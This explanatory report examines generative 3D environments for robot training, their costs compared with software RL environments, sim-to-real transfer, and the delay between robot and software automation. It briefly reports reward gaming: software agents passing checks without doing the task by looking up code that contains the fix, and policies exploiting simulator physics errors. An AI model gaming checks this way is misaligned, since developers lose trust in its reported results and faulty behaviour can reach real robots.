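# Generative 3D environments and the timing of robot automation relative to software automation

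## How robots practise in simulation and what the timing question asks

A generative 3D environment is a simulated place, such as a kitchen table with dishes on it, that an AI model produces from a text description, a video or recordings of robots at work. Roboticists want robots to practise in such places because practice on real hardware is slow. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites RT-1, an early robot-control model from Google, whose roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months to collect. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning has taken agents past human performance in games, mathematics and coding because each attempt there requires so few resources, and that the resources needed for each attempt hold robots back more than any missing algorithm does. If generated worlds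 reduce those requirements, the automation of physical work could follow the automation of knowledge work sooner than people have expected. The timing question is how much sooner, if at all.

### Policies and how they learn

Someone might type "put the cup on the plate" to a robot arm with a camera beside it. Roboticists call the program that turns the camera images and sensor readings into movements a policy. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(*A* | *o*), where *o* is an observation containing the images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own position, and *A* is the short run of future actions the policy produces. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on very similar tasks. Each of the arm's actions has seven numbers, six for how far the gripper should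 move and turn and one for whether it should be open or closed, and the policy issues four actions at a time.

One way to get a policy is imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task many times by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. Training fits the policy to reproduce the person's action for each observation. No one has to define success in code, and the robot doesn't have to try random actions to learn. The weakness is that small errors compound. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of the cup, the camera image no longer resembles anything in the recordings, so the next action is likely to be worse.

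In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error. It attempts the task, a check gives it a reward if it succeeds, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r* is the reward at each step and γ is a number just below 1, so that a cup placed on the plate now counts for more than one placed later. Because the policy makes many mistakes in training, it can learn to recover from them. But it needs a very large number of attempts, and if the only reward comes from finishing the task, a policy that starts from nothing may never receive one. Choi and colleagues therefore began with an imitation policy that sometimes succeeded, and improved it with reinforcement learning.

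Most current work of this kind starts from a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build one by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. Google's RT-2 introduced the name in 2023, and most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) requires a VLA to produce the movement itself, so its definition excludes systems that only choose among ready-made skills.

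Web pretraining gives robots limited help with movement. Kadam and Parsa report tests on π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, in which web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. Data from other robots and other rooms mattered more in unfamiliar homes. A model can learn what a cup looks like from pictures, but it seems to learn how to grip one mostly from data that includes actions. Simulation is one source of such data, and practice on physical robots is another. Physical Intelligence has also run reinforcement learning on physical robots folding laundry and making espresso, and more than doubled the throughput on the hardest of its tasks.

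### What a simulated scene contains

A physics simulator is software that computes motion and contact from programmed physical laws. To put the cup and plate into one, a developer needs much more than a picture of them. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls content simulation-ready when it has usable geometry, physical parameters, working joints for any moving parts, and a file format that a simulator can load. Practice also requires a way to start over and a way to tell success from failure.

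- Shape and scale. The gripper that Choi and colleagues used opens to 74 mm at most, so their pipeline shrinks any generated object too wide for it.
- Collision surfaces. Simulators usually compute contact on a simplified shape assembled from convex pieces, and ignore the detailed surface that the camera view displays. A single convex piece around a cup would seal its mouth with an invisible lid. *SkillWeaver* (2026) describes splitting each object into several pieces so that mugs and bowls stay hollow.
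- Mass and friction. With too little friction the cup slides out of the gripper however well the policy aims. In both *SkillWeaver* and *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), a vision-language model estimates these values from pictures (one teapot got 0.5 kg and a friction coefficient of 1.0). The teapot has no physical original, so nobody can weigh it to check.
- Joints. The cup and the plate have none. A cupboard door needs a hinge with an axis and a limit to its swing.
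- A reset. After each attempt the cup has to go back. A simulator does this instantly; in a laboratory a person does it, or a script, or a second policy that someone had to train.
- A success check.

The check that Choi and colleagues used passes when the object touches the target but not the table or the robot. The robot condition prevents the policy from being rewarded while the robot is still holding the cup against the plate. A cup lying on its side on the plate would still pass. The simulator reports these contacts automatically, whereas on a real table a person, a hand-built checker or another trained model has to judge. The world, the reset and the check together make up a training environment. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that a larger stock of 3D objects does not help by itself, because objects without such annotations cannot yield usable training data.

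### From the simulator to the physical robot

A policy that does well in simulation usually does worse on a physical robot, and this drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. If *J* is the expected total reward, the gap for a policy π is |*J*sim(π) − *J*real(π)|. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this gap from the differences between the simulated and real worlds. Removing all of those differences is impossible but also unnecessary, because a policy can be robust to many of them.

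Much of the error in simulation comes from contact. When real fingers close on a real cup, surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and the grip alternates between sticking and slipping. To stay fast, simulators replace this with contact at single points or with imaginary springs. Real motors also respond late, and real cameras add glare and distortion. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it rewards whatever works in the simulator. A policy can score highly by exploiting an error in the physics, but the same behaviour fails on hardware, sometimes dangerously.

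The standard remedy is domain randomisation, varying the simulation at random during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. Choi and colleagues placed the object anywhere in a 20 by 30 cm rectangle, at any rotation, moved the camera by up to 5 cm along each axis, and changed the lighting. They list no range for mass or friction. They used a controller that offsets gravity on the arm, and found that they could largely skip careful measurement of the robot's physics for picking up and placing objects.

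That may not carry over to harder tasks. He and Xu describe a 2018 project on a four-legged robot in which randomising the physics was not enough, and the engineers first had to improve the simulated motors. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that randomisation varies a physics engine's parameters but not its assumptions. For example, an engine that treats every object as perfectly rigid cannot simulate a paper cup buckling, whatever mass the cup is given.

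Simulating physics has become much faster. Around 2021, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym moved simulation and learning onto a single graphics processor and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier set-ups. One group then trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by having thousands of simulated copies practise in parallel, and the learned controller worked on the physical robot. A walking robot needs little scenery, but one that handles household objects needs to practise in many different simulated rooms with many different cups, all of which people have had to build.

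### Three kinds of generated world

Generative models can take over that building work in different ways. Some generate scenes from text. In the pipeline of Choi and colleagues, a language model turns "put the pen in the pen holder" into a plan of objects and their relations, and a 3D generator makes the objects and lays them out. Other systems reconstruct a real place. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video of a scene and produces a digital twin, a simulated copy, and then digital cousins, which change the objects, the layout or the task while keeping what the robot needs in order to act. In both cases a conventional physics simulator still computes what happens when the gripper touches the cup, so errors come mainly from its inputs, such as a wrong mass or a surface that isn't fully closed. Learned simulators replace the programmed physics with a model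 trained on recordings to predict what the camera will show after each robot action. No programmed rule prevents the predicted video from showing a cup sinking through a plate. Developers often use a second model to check whether the video ends in success.

People use the term "world models" for all of these, and also for video generators unrelated to robots. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by output. World Labs, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chip maker AMD. The taxonomy starts from a loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world (every object, position and velocity), and the agent receives a partial view of that state. A renderer outputs the view as pixels for people to look at, a simulator outputs the state, and a planner outputs actions. A VLA is therefore a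 planner.

The division explains why a beautiful world may be useless for practice. Suppose a renderer produces a flawless film of the cup and the plate. The success check tests whether the cup is touching the plate, but the film contains only pixels that look like contact. It also doesn't determine how hard the gripper can squeeze before the cup slips. World Labs concludes that the output of renderers "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". A 3D model can also fail if its surfaces pass through one another or its scale is wrong.

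Simulated rooms that look good aren't always useful for robot practice, and for some purposes good looks aren't necessary. *SceneSmith* (2026) found that none of the rooms generated by earlier systems would run in a physics simulator, because the objects had no collision surfaces, mass or friction. To compare those rooms with its own, it added collision surfaces and assumed that everything was as dense as water. In 2017, a team trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random, unrealistic textures, and the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

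World Labs sells a tool for generating 3D worlds, so it has a commercial reason to call simulation the linchpin of the field. Its categories also fit learned simulators poorly, because these often output pixels, like a renderer, but the pixels depend on the robot's actions. Only experiments can show whether learned simulators predict the consequences of actions correctly often enough for robots to practise in them.

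### The automation delay

The automation delay is the time between software reaching a given level of automation in knowledge work and robots reaching the same level in physical work. If software reaches level *x* in year *S*(*x*) and robots reach it in year *R*(*x*), the delay is *R*(*x*) − *S*(*x*). The level could be half of all tasks or half of all paid hours, as long as it is the same for software and robots. Moravec's paradox, the observation that a toddler's motor skills are harder to automate than an adult's reasoning, is one reason to expect a positive delay.

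Yang recommends learned world models for computer use and machine-learning engineering as well as for robotics, so these models could speed up both software and physical automation. If they brought both forward by two years, the delay between the two would stay the same.

"Reaching a level" is also ambiguous, because at least three dates could count.

The capability date is when a robot can first do the task to a given standard, and it depends heavily on the standard chosen. World Labs wrote in June 2026 that almost all robot demonstrations had taken place in tightly constrained laboratory settings, with few kinds of object and short tasks. In 2025, however, π0.5 cleaned homes that were not in its training data, although a successful demonstration in a new home is still far from dependable daily work. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after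 small changes to the scene.

The payback date is when the robot becomes worth paying for. A robot that places a cup correctly 95 times in 100 can, in a sense, do the task, but it will get through twenty cups without a mishap only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power, if mishaps are independent). Its owner has to add the cost of breakages and repairs to the wages of whoever steps in when it gets stuck, and compare the total with the cost of a person doing the same work.

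The scale date is when enough robots exist to matter for the economy. Manufacturers have to build each one, including its motors, gears and hands, whereas a company can copy a capable software agent as soon as it has the computing power. The three dates may therefore fall close together for software but could be many years apart for robots. Comparing the capability date for software with the scale date for robots overstates the delay in both capability and scale.

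### The argument in four links

The case for a shorter delay is a chain, and evidence for one link says little about the next.

1. Generative models make training environments cheaper. Cost accounts can show this, provided they include the labour of checking and repairing what the models produce as well as the price of producing it.
2. Cheaper environments make robots more capable. The right evidence is a controlled experiment that changes the training environments, holds the rest fixed and measures success on physical robots. If the real obstacle is clumsy hands or a poor sense of touch, more kitchens won't help much. The existing evidence also has known weaknesses. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, of which simulation is only one part: 145 isolated the thing whose benefit they claimed, only 15 of those also reported how much results varied,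 and He and Xu found no independent replication.
3. More capable robots go to work. Records of paid deployments bear on this, and laboratory success rates mostly don't, because a buyer also cares about speed, safety and the cost of supervision.
4. Deployment shortens the delay. For this to hold, the gain has to bring the robots' date forward by more than the software date moves in the same period, and manufacturers have to build enough robots for the chosen level of automation. Economic models and production estimates are the relevant evidence here, and a robot that performs perfectly in a new kitchen does not supply it.

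## What a training environment costs for a robot and for a software agent

A developer pays once to build a training environment, then pays a little more each time a policy attempts a task in it. If building the environment costs *F* and running each attempt costs *m*, the average cost per attempt over *N* attempts is *F*/*N* + *m*. Models that generate scenes lower *F* but have little effect on *m*, which physics simulators had already made very small.

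### Scenes built by hand

The best cost records for hand-built scenes are from 2021 to 2024 and are now outdated. Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) report in *Habitat 2.0* that professional 3D artists spent more than 900 hours making ReplicaCAD, a simulated copy of one real apartment. ReplicaCAD has 92 objects and 111 layouts. The team already had a photorealistic 3D scan of the apartment, but a robot can't open a drawer or lift a mug in a static scan, so the artists modelled nearly every object again. Each model then needed physical annotations, such as mass and joints. Dividing all the hours among the objects gives about ten hours per object, and dividing them among the layouts instead gives about eight hours per layout.

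In *ProcTHOR* (2022), artists spent about 320 hours building ten larger houses, or about 32 hours per house, even though most of the objects came from an existing library. Kitchen counters and cabinets, which they modelled from scratch, took the longest.

Ready-made 3D models can still need substantial manual work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) bought scenes and objects from online marketplaces for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities. The team had to fix the models by hand because they lacked joints, buttons and category labels, had faulty lighting and part boundaries, faced in inconsistent directions, and had poor physical properties. Some restaurants also came without kitchens and some offices without toilets, so the team hired designers to combine separate models.

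Other groups can then reuse the work. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) took its apartments from ReplicaCAD and added realistic grasping. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023) supplies 211 houses with 18,656 objects by professional artists. Reuse spreads the building cost over many users, but it also means many policies are trained in the same few homes.

### Data from physical robots

The main alternative to simulation is to pay people to steer robots, and current prices for this are hard to find. In a Korean blog post, *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가*, Lee (2026) cites a data vendor's figure of $80 to $150 an hour for collecting humanoid motion data. As a seller's own number, it is only a rough guide. At that rate, a one-minute demonstration costs $1.33 to $2.50, not counting time to reset the scene.

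Robot training datasets are small. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) compares the 14 to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train two large language models with two robot datasets, one of about a million episodes and one of 92,000. An episode is the full record of one attempt at a task. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) puts the largest current language models at tens of trillions of tokens, so the 14 to 15 trillion figure is already somewhat old. The ratio of tokens to episodes is meaningless, because one episode may hold hundreds of images. Assuming an average episode lasts 30 seconds, a million episodes amount to a little under one year of continuous robot activity.

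Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, compares training data for robots and language models in units of time. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text language models learn from, a figure he calls the data gap. Fifteen trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping about 86,000 years, close to Goldberg's estimate. Teleoperation closes the gap slowly because eight hours of work yield eight hours of data. At the vendor's price, 100,000 years of teleoperation would cost between $70 billion and $131 billion.

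The weak point in this comparison is the assumption that a robot needs an hour of movement for each hour a person would spend reading. Nobody has shown this to be true. Goldberg expects robots to need more, because moving is harder than writing. They could instead need less, because vision-language-action models (VLAs) are already pretrained.

Simulation can easily supply the volume. The simulator of Szot and colleagues ran at 850 times real time on one machine with eight graphics processors, so 118 such machines could produce 100,000 years of simulated activity in a year. But all of it would take place in one apartment with 92 objects. Goldberg said in 2025 that simulation had worked well for running and acrobatics but not for dexterous work with the hands. By 2021 the cost of producing enough simulated activity was therefore a solved problem, but the cost of making it varied and realistic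 remained.

### What AI companies pay for software environments

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 new companies selling practice environments to AI labs. A copy of a website, such as a food-delivery service, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI and heard a figure of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

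These environments aren't cheap to build. A house from *ProcTHOR* costs only $1,600, assuming artists earn $50 an hour. But attempts at tasks can be cheap. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), one run through all 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, cost about $25 with a small model, or about three cents per attempt. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance work, implies a cost of about one cent per attempt with open models and 6 to 29 cents with Anthropic's Claude models at list prices.

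Hard training tasks cost more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes about 100,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, or $1.50 per attempt. Mechanize sells such tasks and argues that labs should pay more for good ones. A lab's own cost is probably lower, because list prices include a margin. Even so, a long software attempt can cost about as much as a one-minute robot demonstration, so cost per attempt doesn't fully explain why software agents get so much more practice.

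How the attempts run explains the rest. A lab can copy a software environment exactly, and Kourabi and Patel report that some labs can run more than 10,000 copies at once. The lab resets a copy by restoring saved files, and a program checks the result, so nobody has to watch. An agent trained on code repositories later does its paid work on the same kind of repository with the same tools, so it faces hardly any equivalent of the sim-to-real gap.

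Programmers have also left behind a large stock of nearly ready-made training tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes in public repositories. A language model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the project's tests before and after the change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing else breaks. This produces 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting number, with almost no human labour. Robot developers have no comparable archive of kitchens, each with a record of a chore and a test of whether it was done properly.

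Software environments also have defects. Copied websites are often too buggy to be useful, according to one researcher Barber and Denain interviewed. Agents also find ways to pass the check without doing the task, such as by looking up a later version of the code that contains the fix. Environment makers revise their environments many times to prevent this.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing, estimates Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions a year and growing quickly. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* gives $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese labs, but this covers all their business with American data-labelling firms. At the vendor's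 price, $1 billion would buy roughly 760 to 1,430 years of teleoperated data, about 1% of Goldberg's gap.

### Whether cheap practice explains where AI excels

Yang credits cheap practice for AI's early successes at Go, mathematics and coding, and adds that slow feedback makes learning unstable. By the time a slow attempt produces a reward, training may have updated the policy many times. The algorithm must correct for this by weighting the old attempt by π_new(*a* | *o*)/π_old(*a* | *o*), the ratio of the new and old probabilities of the action taken. If each update raises the action's probability by 5%, the ratio after 50 updates is about 11. Either a few old attempts then dominate the training, or the algorithm caps their weights and learns little from them.

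Pretraining is the obvious confounder. Language models had been trained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of code and mathematics, before they practised either, so those fields had both cheap environments and abundant data. Go is better evidence for Yang, because a later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. But Go, unlike chores, has exact rules and an unambiguous winner.

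Machine-learning engineering is a closer comparison. It draws on much the same text and code as ordinary programming, but an attempt may involve training a model for hours or days. In February 2026, Yang listed it among the fields where AI lagged. This supports the argument, but such projects are also longer than coding puzzles and harder to grade, which could also explain the lag.

Robots have struggled to learn whole household chores even in simulation. By 2021, a simulated robot could make about 50,000 one-minute attempts an hour on a single eight-processor machine. Szot and colleagues used that speed to teach separate skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer, but could not train one policy to carry out a whole chore. The physics of gripping wasn't the obstacle, because the simulator automatically snapped objects within 15 cm into the gripper. Li and colleagues later found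 that even a single household activity was extremely hard for the reinforcement learning methods they tested. Both results came from simulation, so a sim-to-real gap can't explain them.

Those policies were not VLAs, however, which suggests how the two explanations fit together. A policy learns nothing from practice if every attempt fails. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2 or 3% before training on a task. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73). At 0.01%, the chance is below 1%. Pretraining and demonstrations can raise a policy's success rate enough for cheap attempts to be useful, so on this view cheaper environments would help robots more now than in 2021.

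### Which costs generation removes

Generation saves the most on object shapes. *SR-Platform* (Lim, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system from Strike Robotics that turns a written description into a scene for MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. A language model writes design code for each object, typically in 18 seconds. The artists of ReplicaCAD took roughly ten hours per object, and SimFoundry, which copies real objects from video, takes about five minutes. Of 300 first attempts, 34 needed a retry, and after repeated failures the Strike Robotics system substitutes a simplified shape. The method suits shelves, boxes and machine parts better than soft or irregular objects.

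Physical values are now quick to fill in, but no cheaper to verify.

Laying out a scene already took little work before people used generative models for it. In 2022, *ProcTHOR* used ordinary scripts to produce a million houses from a fixed library of objects. A language model lets users request a particular arrangement, such as a cluttered laboratory bench, but generating objects that no library contains saves more work.

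Li and colleagues paid crowd workers to define each of 1,000 activities by describing its start and goal. *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether simulated embodied agents can keep track of what others know, uses a language model to generate tasks for $0.74 each. A usable task costs $9.70 because the pipeline discards about twelve candidates for each one it keeps.

Writing a success check requires many small decisions. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, a door counts as open once it passes 5% of its range, and a chicken leg counts as cooked at 74 °C. Language models can now write the reward functions used in training. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that designing the reward and observations for a robot-arm task took $3.42 in model fees and under four hours of computing. A person still has to confirm that a policy with a high reward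 has done what the developer wanted. The system of Lim and colleagues doesn't produce tasks or rewards.

Someone still has to validate generated environments against reality by setting up real objects, running the policy on a real robot and comparing the results with those from simulation. Generated scenes may need more of this validation than hand-built copies of real rooms, because their objects have no originals to measure.

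### Claims of weeks cut to minutes

Vendors describe much larger savings. World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) reports that two researchers using Marble, the company's 3D world generator, created and tested new worlds "within minutes" and cut the time spent preparing environments by over 90%. It gives no timings, number of scenes or hand-built baseline. The two figures also don't agree, since a 90% cut to a two-week job of 80 hours would leave eight hours, not minutes.

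Marble produced only the static kitchen, and the robot, pan, boxes and microwave came from other tools. In a warehouse demonstration, one of the researchers added the conveyor belt and boxes by hand. Working doors and drawers were planned but not yet available. The page lists better transfer to real robots among its results but describes no test on a physical robot.

NVIDIA says in a tutorial that the same workflow replaces weeks of modelling with "mere hours". The tutorial skips generation by starting from a ready-made kitchen in Marble's gallery. The user then moves the scene by hand until its floor is level, and judges the scale by eye against a one-metre cube. Errors in these steps matter when a robot has to handle objects. A 72 mm box fits in the 74 mm gripper of Choi and colleagues, for example, but if the scale were 5% too large, the box would measure 75.6 mm and wouldn't fit. The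 tutorial ends when a wheeled robot, driven from the keyboard, bumps into the counters and doesn't fall through the floor. That is a reasonable test of a backdrop, but a manipulation task would need much more.

Lim and colleagues offer better evidence, though they too have a product to promote. Their figure of about 50 seconds for a five-object scene is an estimate that adds up the typical times of the separate stages:

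*T* ≈ *T*plan + ⌈*n*/5⌉ × *T*object + *T*layout + *T*assembly ≈ 16 + 18 + 16 + under 1 seconds

Here *n* is the number of new objects, which the system makes five at a time. The estimate is probably too low, because each batch is ready only when its slowest object is, and that object usually takes longer than 18 seconds. But even several minutes would be a tiny fraction of the time an artist would need.

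### One hundred scenes by hand and generated

Suppose a developer wants 100 furnished houses, each with one task. That number is realistic because Choi and colleagues trained in 100 generated scenes. The example assumes 100 new objects per house, since the 15 older houses in Li and colleagues' benchmark hold 97 on average. It also assumes that skilled labour costs $50 an hour. It leaves out the cost of computing for training and a customer's cost of integrating each robot.

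| Cost | By hand | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, physical values and layout | 32 hours per house, as in *ProcTHOR*: $160,000 | 11 machine hours by the formula of Lim and colleagues; 10,200 model calls at 2 cents (assumed): $200 |
| Inspection and repair | Part of the artists' hours (assumed) | One minute to inspect each object, half an hour to repair 5% of them (assumed): $21,000 |
| Tasks and success checks | $200 each, the low end of software prices (assumed to carry over): $20,000 | $13 each, from *EnactToM* and *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, plus half an hour of review (assumed): $3,800 |
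| Validation on physical robots | 200 staffed hours at $115 (assumed): $23,000 | The same: $23,000 |
| Total | $203,000 | $48,000 |

Generation makes the first row almost 800 times cheaper and the whole project about four times cheaper. The fourfold figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If 20% of the objects need repair, the project is only 2.4 times cheaper. If 100 layouts of a single apartment are enough, the work might take artists only 900 hours, as it did for ReplicaCAD, and generation would then cut the cost by less than half. The generated column may also understate the cost, because Lim and colleagues tested much smaller scenes and warn that their system may fail on dense, multi-room ones.

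Larger projects change the breakdown of costs again. If a project used 10,000 houses and validation still took 200 hours, inspection and repair would make up over 80% of the total cost of the generated houses. A program that reliably detected sealed mugs and stuck doors would then save far more money than a faster generator.

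## Experiments with scenes generated from text

Generated scenes are useful only if robots that train in them do better at real tasks. Choi and colleagues, at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, ran the most direct test of this for scenes generated from text. They used 100 generated tabletop scenes to improve a pretrained VLA, then tested the VLA on a physical robot arm. All four researchers had also helped develop EmbodiedGen, which generated the scenes, so they had an interest in its success.

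### From a sentence to a trained policy

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, plans each scene. Its plan is a scene graph, a list that links each object to whatever supports or contains it. For the task "put the cup on the plate", the room contains a table, with the cup, the plate and perhaps a fork on it. GPT-4o also gives each object a role, such as target or distractor (the fork), so a developer can make a task harder by asking for more distractors.

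EmbodiedGen then makes each object by generating a picture, removing its background and converting it into a 3D shape. The current version, described in *EmbodiedGen V2*, places the table before the things on it, and larger objects before smaller ones. For each object, it tries positions on the supporting surface until it finds one where the object won't fall off or overlap anything and, if the robot has to handle it, is within reach. The simulator then lets everything settle under gravity.

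GPT-4o checks whether each picture shows the right object, whether the 3D shape is complete, and whether the shape still matches the description. Between 75% and 92% of attempts pass each check, and the pipeline retries the failures, so an accepted object takes 1.37 attempts on average. People inspected the 100 finished scenes and found 85 usable without changes. Most of the others contained an object of the wrong size or in a poor starting position.

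Generating a scene took about 47 minutes on one graphics processor, with over half of that time spent on the background. Using a library of ready-made objects cut the time to about two minutes. At 47 minutes each, 100 scenes take 78 processor-hours. Training in the scenes took eight processors five days, or 960 processor-hours, which is about twelve times the processor time needed to generate them.

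Choi and colleagues ran the practice in ManiSkill 3, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene at once. They started with a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, trained to imitate real robot demonstrations from the BridgeV2 dataset. Over 70% of these demonstrations show a robot picking something up and placing it elsewhere. This policy succeeded in 9.7% of simulated attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

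Reinforcement learning also needs the probability of each action, which the original VLA doesn't provide. The VLA starts from random numbers and refines them into an action in ten fixed steps, a method called flow matching. Choi and colleagues cut the ten steps to one and added learned random noise to the output, so the action follows a normal distribution and its probability has a simple formula. Each update raises the ratio of the action's new and old probabilities to the power 0.2, with no further gain from moving the result outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if an update raises an action's probability by half, the result is 1.5^0.2 ≈ 1.08, which is within the range. Without the exponent, many updates hit the limit and training collapsed. Using a single step also cut the time to choose an action from 0.27 to 0.10 seconds.

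### How success changed with the number of scenes

Choi and colleagues drew three random sets of 50 scenes from the 100. Within each set they trained separate policies on the first 1, 3, 10, 25 and 50 scenes, then tested them on the 50 scenes outside the set, with 100 attempts per scene. The table gives averages over the three sets.

| Generated scenes in training | Success in those scenes | Success in unseen scenes | Difference (points) |
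|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 |

Three more policies, each trained on all 100 scenes, averaged 78.9%. The policy that Choi and colleagues later ran on the physical arm reached 79.8% in simulation, up from 9.7% before reinforcement learning.

Going from 25 to 50 scenes made almost no difference to success in unseen scenes. More variety could have stopped helping, or the policy could have practised too little in each scene, because every policy was trained with the same amount of computing and doubling the number of scenes halved the practice in each. The falling success in the training scenes suggests too little practice. A policy seldom does better in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, and with 50 scenes the success rates in unseen and training scenes were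 only 2.6 points apart, so most further improvement would have to come from learning the training scenes better. Choi and colleagues suspect that larger training batches would help, but considered them impractical.

The unseen scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes and probably share its peculiarities. Choi and colleagues therefore built two more test sets by hand. One has 18 scenes with Google's 3D scans of real household objects, and the other has 25 scenes with objects from Hunyuan3D-2.1, another 3D generator. Many of the objects, such as a hammer and a toy school bus, were of kinds that never appeared in training. Policies trained on one scene succeeded about 42% of the time on both sets. The highest average success rates were 62.7% on the scanned objects, with 25 training scenes, and 63.3% on the Hunyuan3D objects, with 50 training scenes.

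These results are 17 to 22 points below what the same policies achieved in their training scenes. More scenes from one generator helped with unfamiliar objects, but going to 100 scenes brought no further gain on either set. Adding still more scenes from that generator may not close the gap.

### Generated scenes against hand-made ones

No policy had trained on either of the two extra test sets, so they also allow a comparison with hand-made scenes. Choi and colleagues trained one policy in three hand-built tabletop scenes from SimplerEnv, which is designed for evaluating robot policies. The policy succeeded 96.7% of the time in those scenes, but only 35.2% on the scanned objects and 38.4% on the Hunyuan3D objects.

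Policies trained in three generated scenes reached 48.8% and 50.0%, a lead of 12 to 14 points with equal numbers of scenes. With 25 to 50 generated scenes, the lead grew to 25 to 28 points, so about half of the advantage came from having more scenes and the rest from their content.

The evidence on hand-made scenes is weak because it comes from one training run in three similar scenes. Training in 50 varied scenes built by hand might work just as well, though building them would take a developer many hours. The comparison supports generation as a way to get variety with less work, but it doesn't show that generated scenes are better for practice than equally varied hand-made ones.

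### What happened on the physical arm

Choi and colleagues tested the policy in 12 real tabletop scenes, with ten attempts per scene before reinforcement learning and ten after. Success rose from 21.7% to 75%. The share of attempts in which the arm at least grasped and lifted the right object rose from 45% to 88.3%.

Most of the improvement was in physical skill. Missed grasps, drops and similar errors fell from 66.7% of attempts to 18.3%, while mistakes about what to do, such as picking up the wrong object, fell from 18.3% to 6.7%. The policy also improved with objects that weren't in its training scenes, such as a screwdriver, which it put in a basket in five of ten attempts, compared with none before. Many of the remaining failures happened when an object rolled out of the arm's reach.

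A rise of 53 points over 240 attempts is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much the generated scenes contributed. Reinforcement learning in hand-made scenes might also have improved the policy on hardware. Choi and colleagues didn't test the SimplerEnv policy on the arm, or the policies trained on 1 to 50 scenes. All their evidence that more scenes help, and that generated scenes beat hand-made ones, comes from simulation.

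*EmbodiedGen V2* reports a later experiment in which Choi and Xu used generated scenes to train a policy to stack cubes. Real-world success rose from 43.1% to 88.9% over 144 attempts, but this was again a before-and-after comparison, with the same limitation.

Both tasks involve picking up rigid objects and putting them down. Choi and colleagues chose pick-and-place mainly because EmbodiedGen couldn't reliably make the objects that other tasks need. They don't claim that the benefit of more scenes extends to other skills, robots or VLAs.

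### Scenes assembled by rule

Scripts can also build scenes from library objects, as *ProcTHOR* did. If robots learn as much in these scenes as in generated ones, generative models may not be needed for variety. The largest test of this is *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. It uses MolmoSpaces, a collection of over 200,000 script-built indoor scenes, and adds objects from open libraries of 3D models.

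The pipeline uses a scripted planner instead of reinforcement learning. The planner knows the exact position of every object and carries out each task in simulation, and the pipeline saves the successful attempts as demonstrations. This produced 1.7 million demonstrations in 94,200 environments, or about 5,700 hours of robot activity. Each hour of activity cost $2 to $5 in computing, compared with the $80 to $150 a vendor quoted for motion data from people. The policies then learned by imitation, without any data from physical robots.

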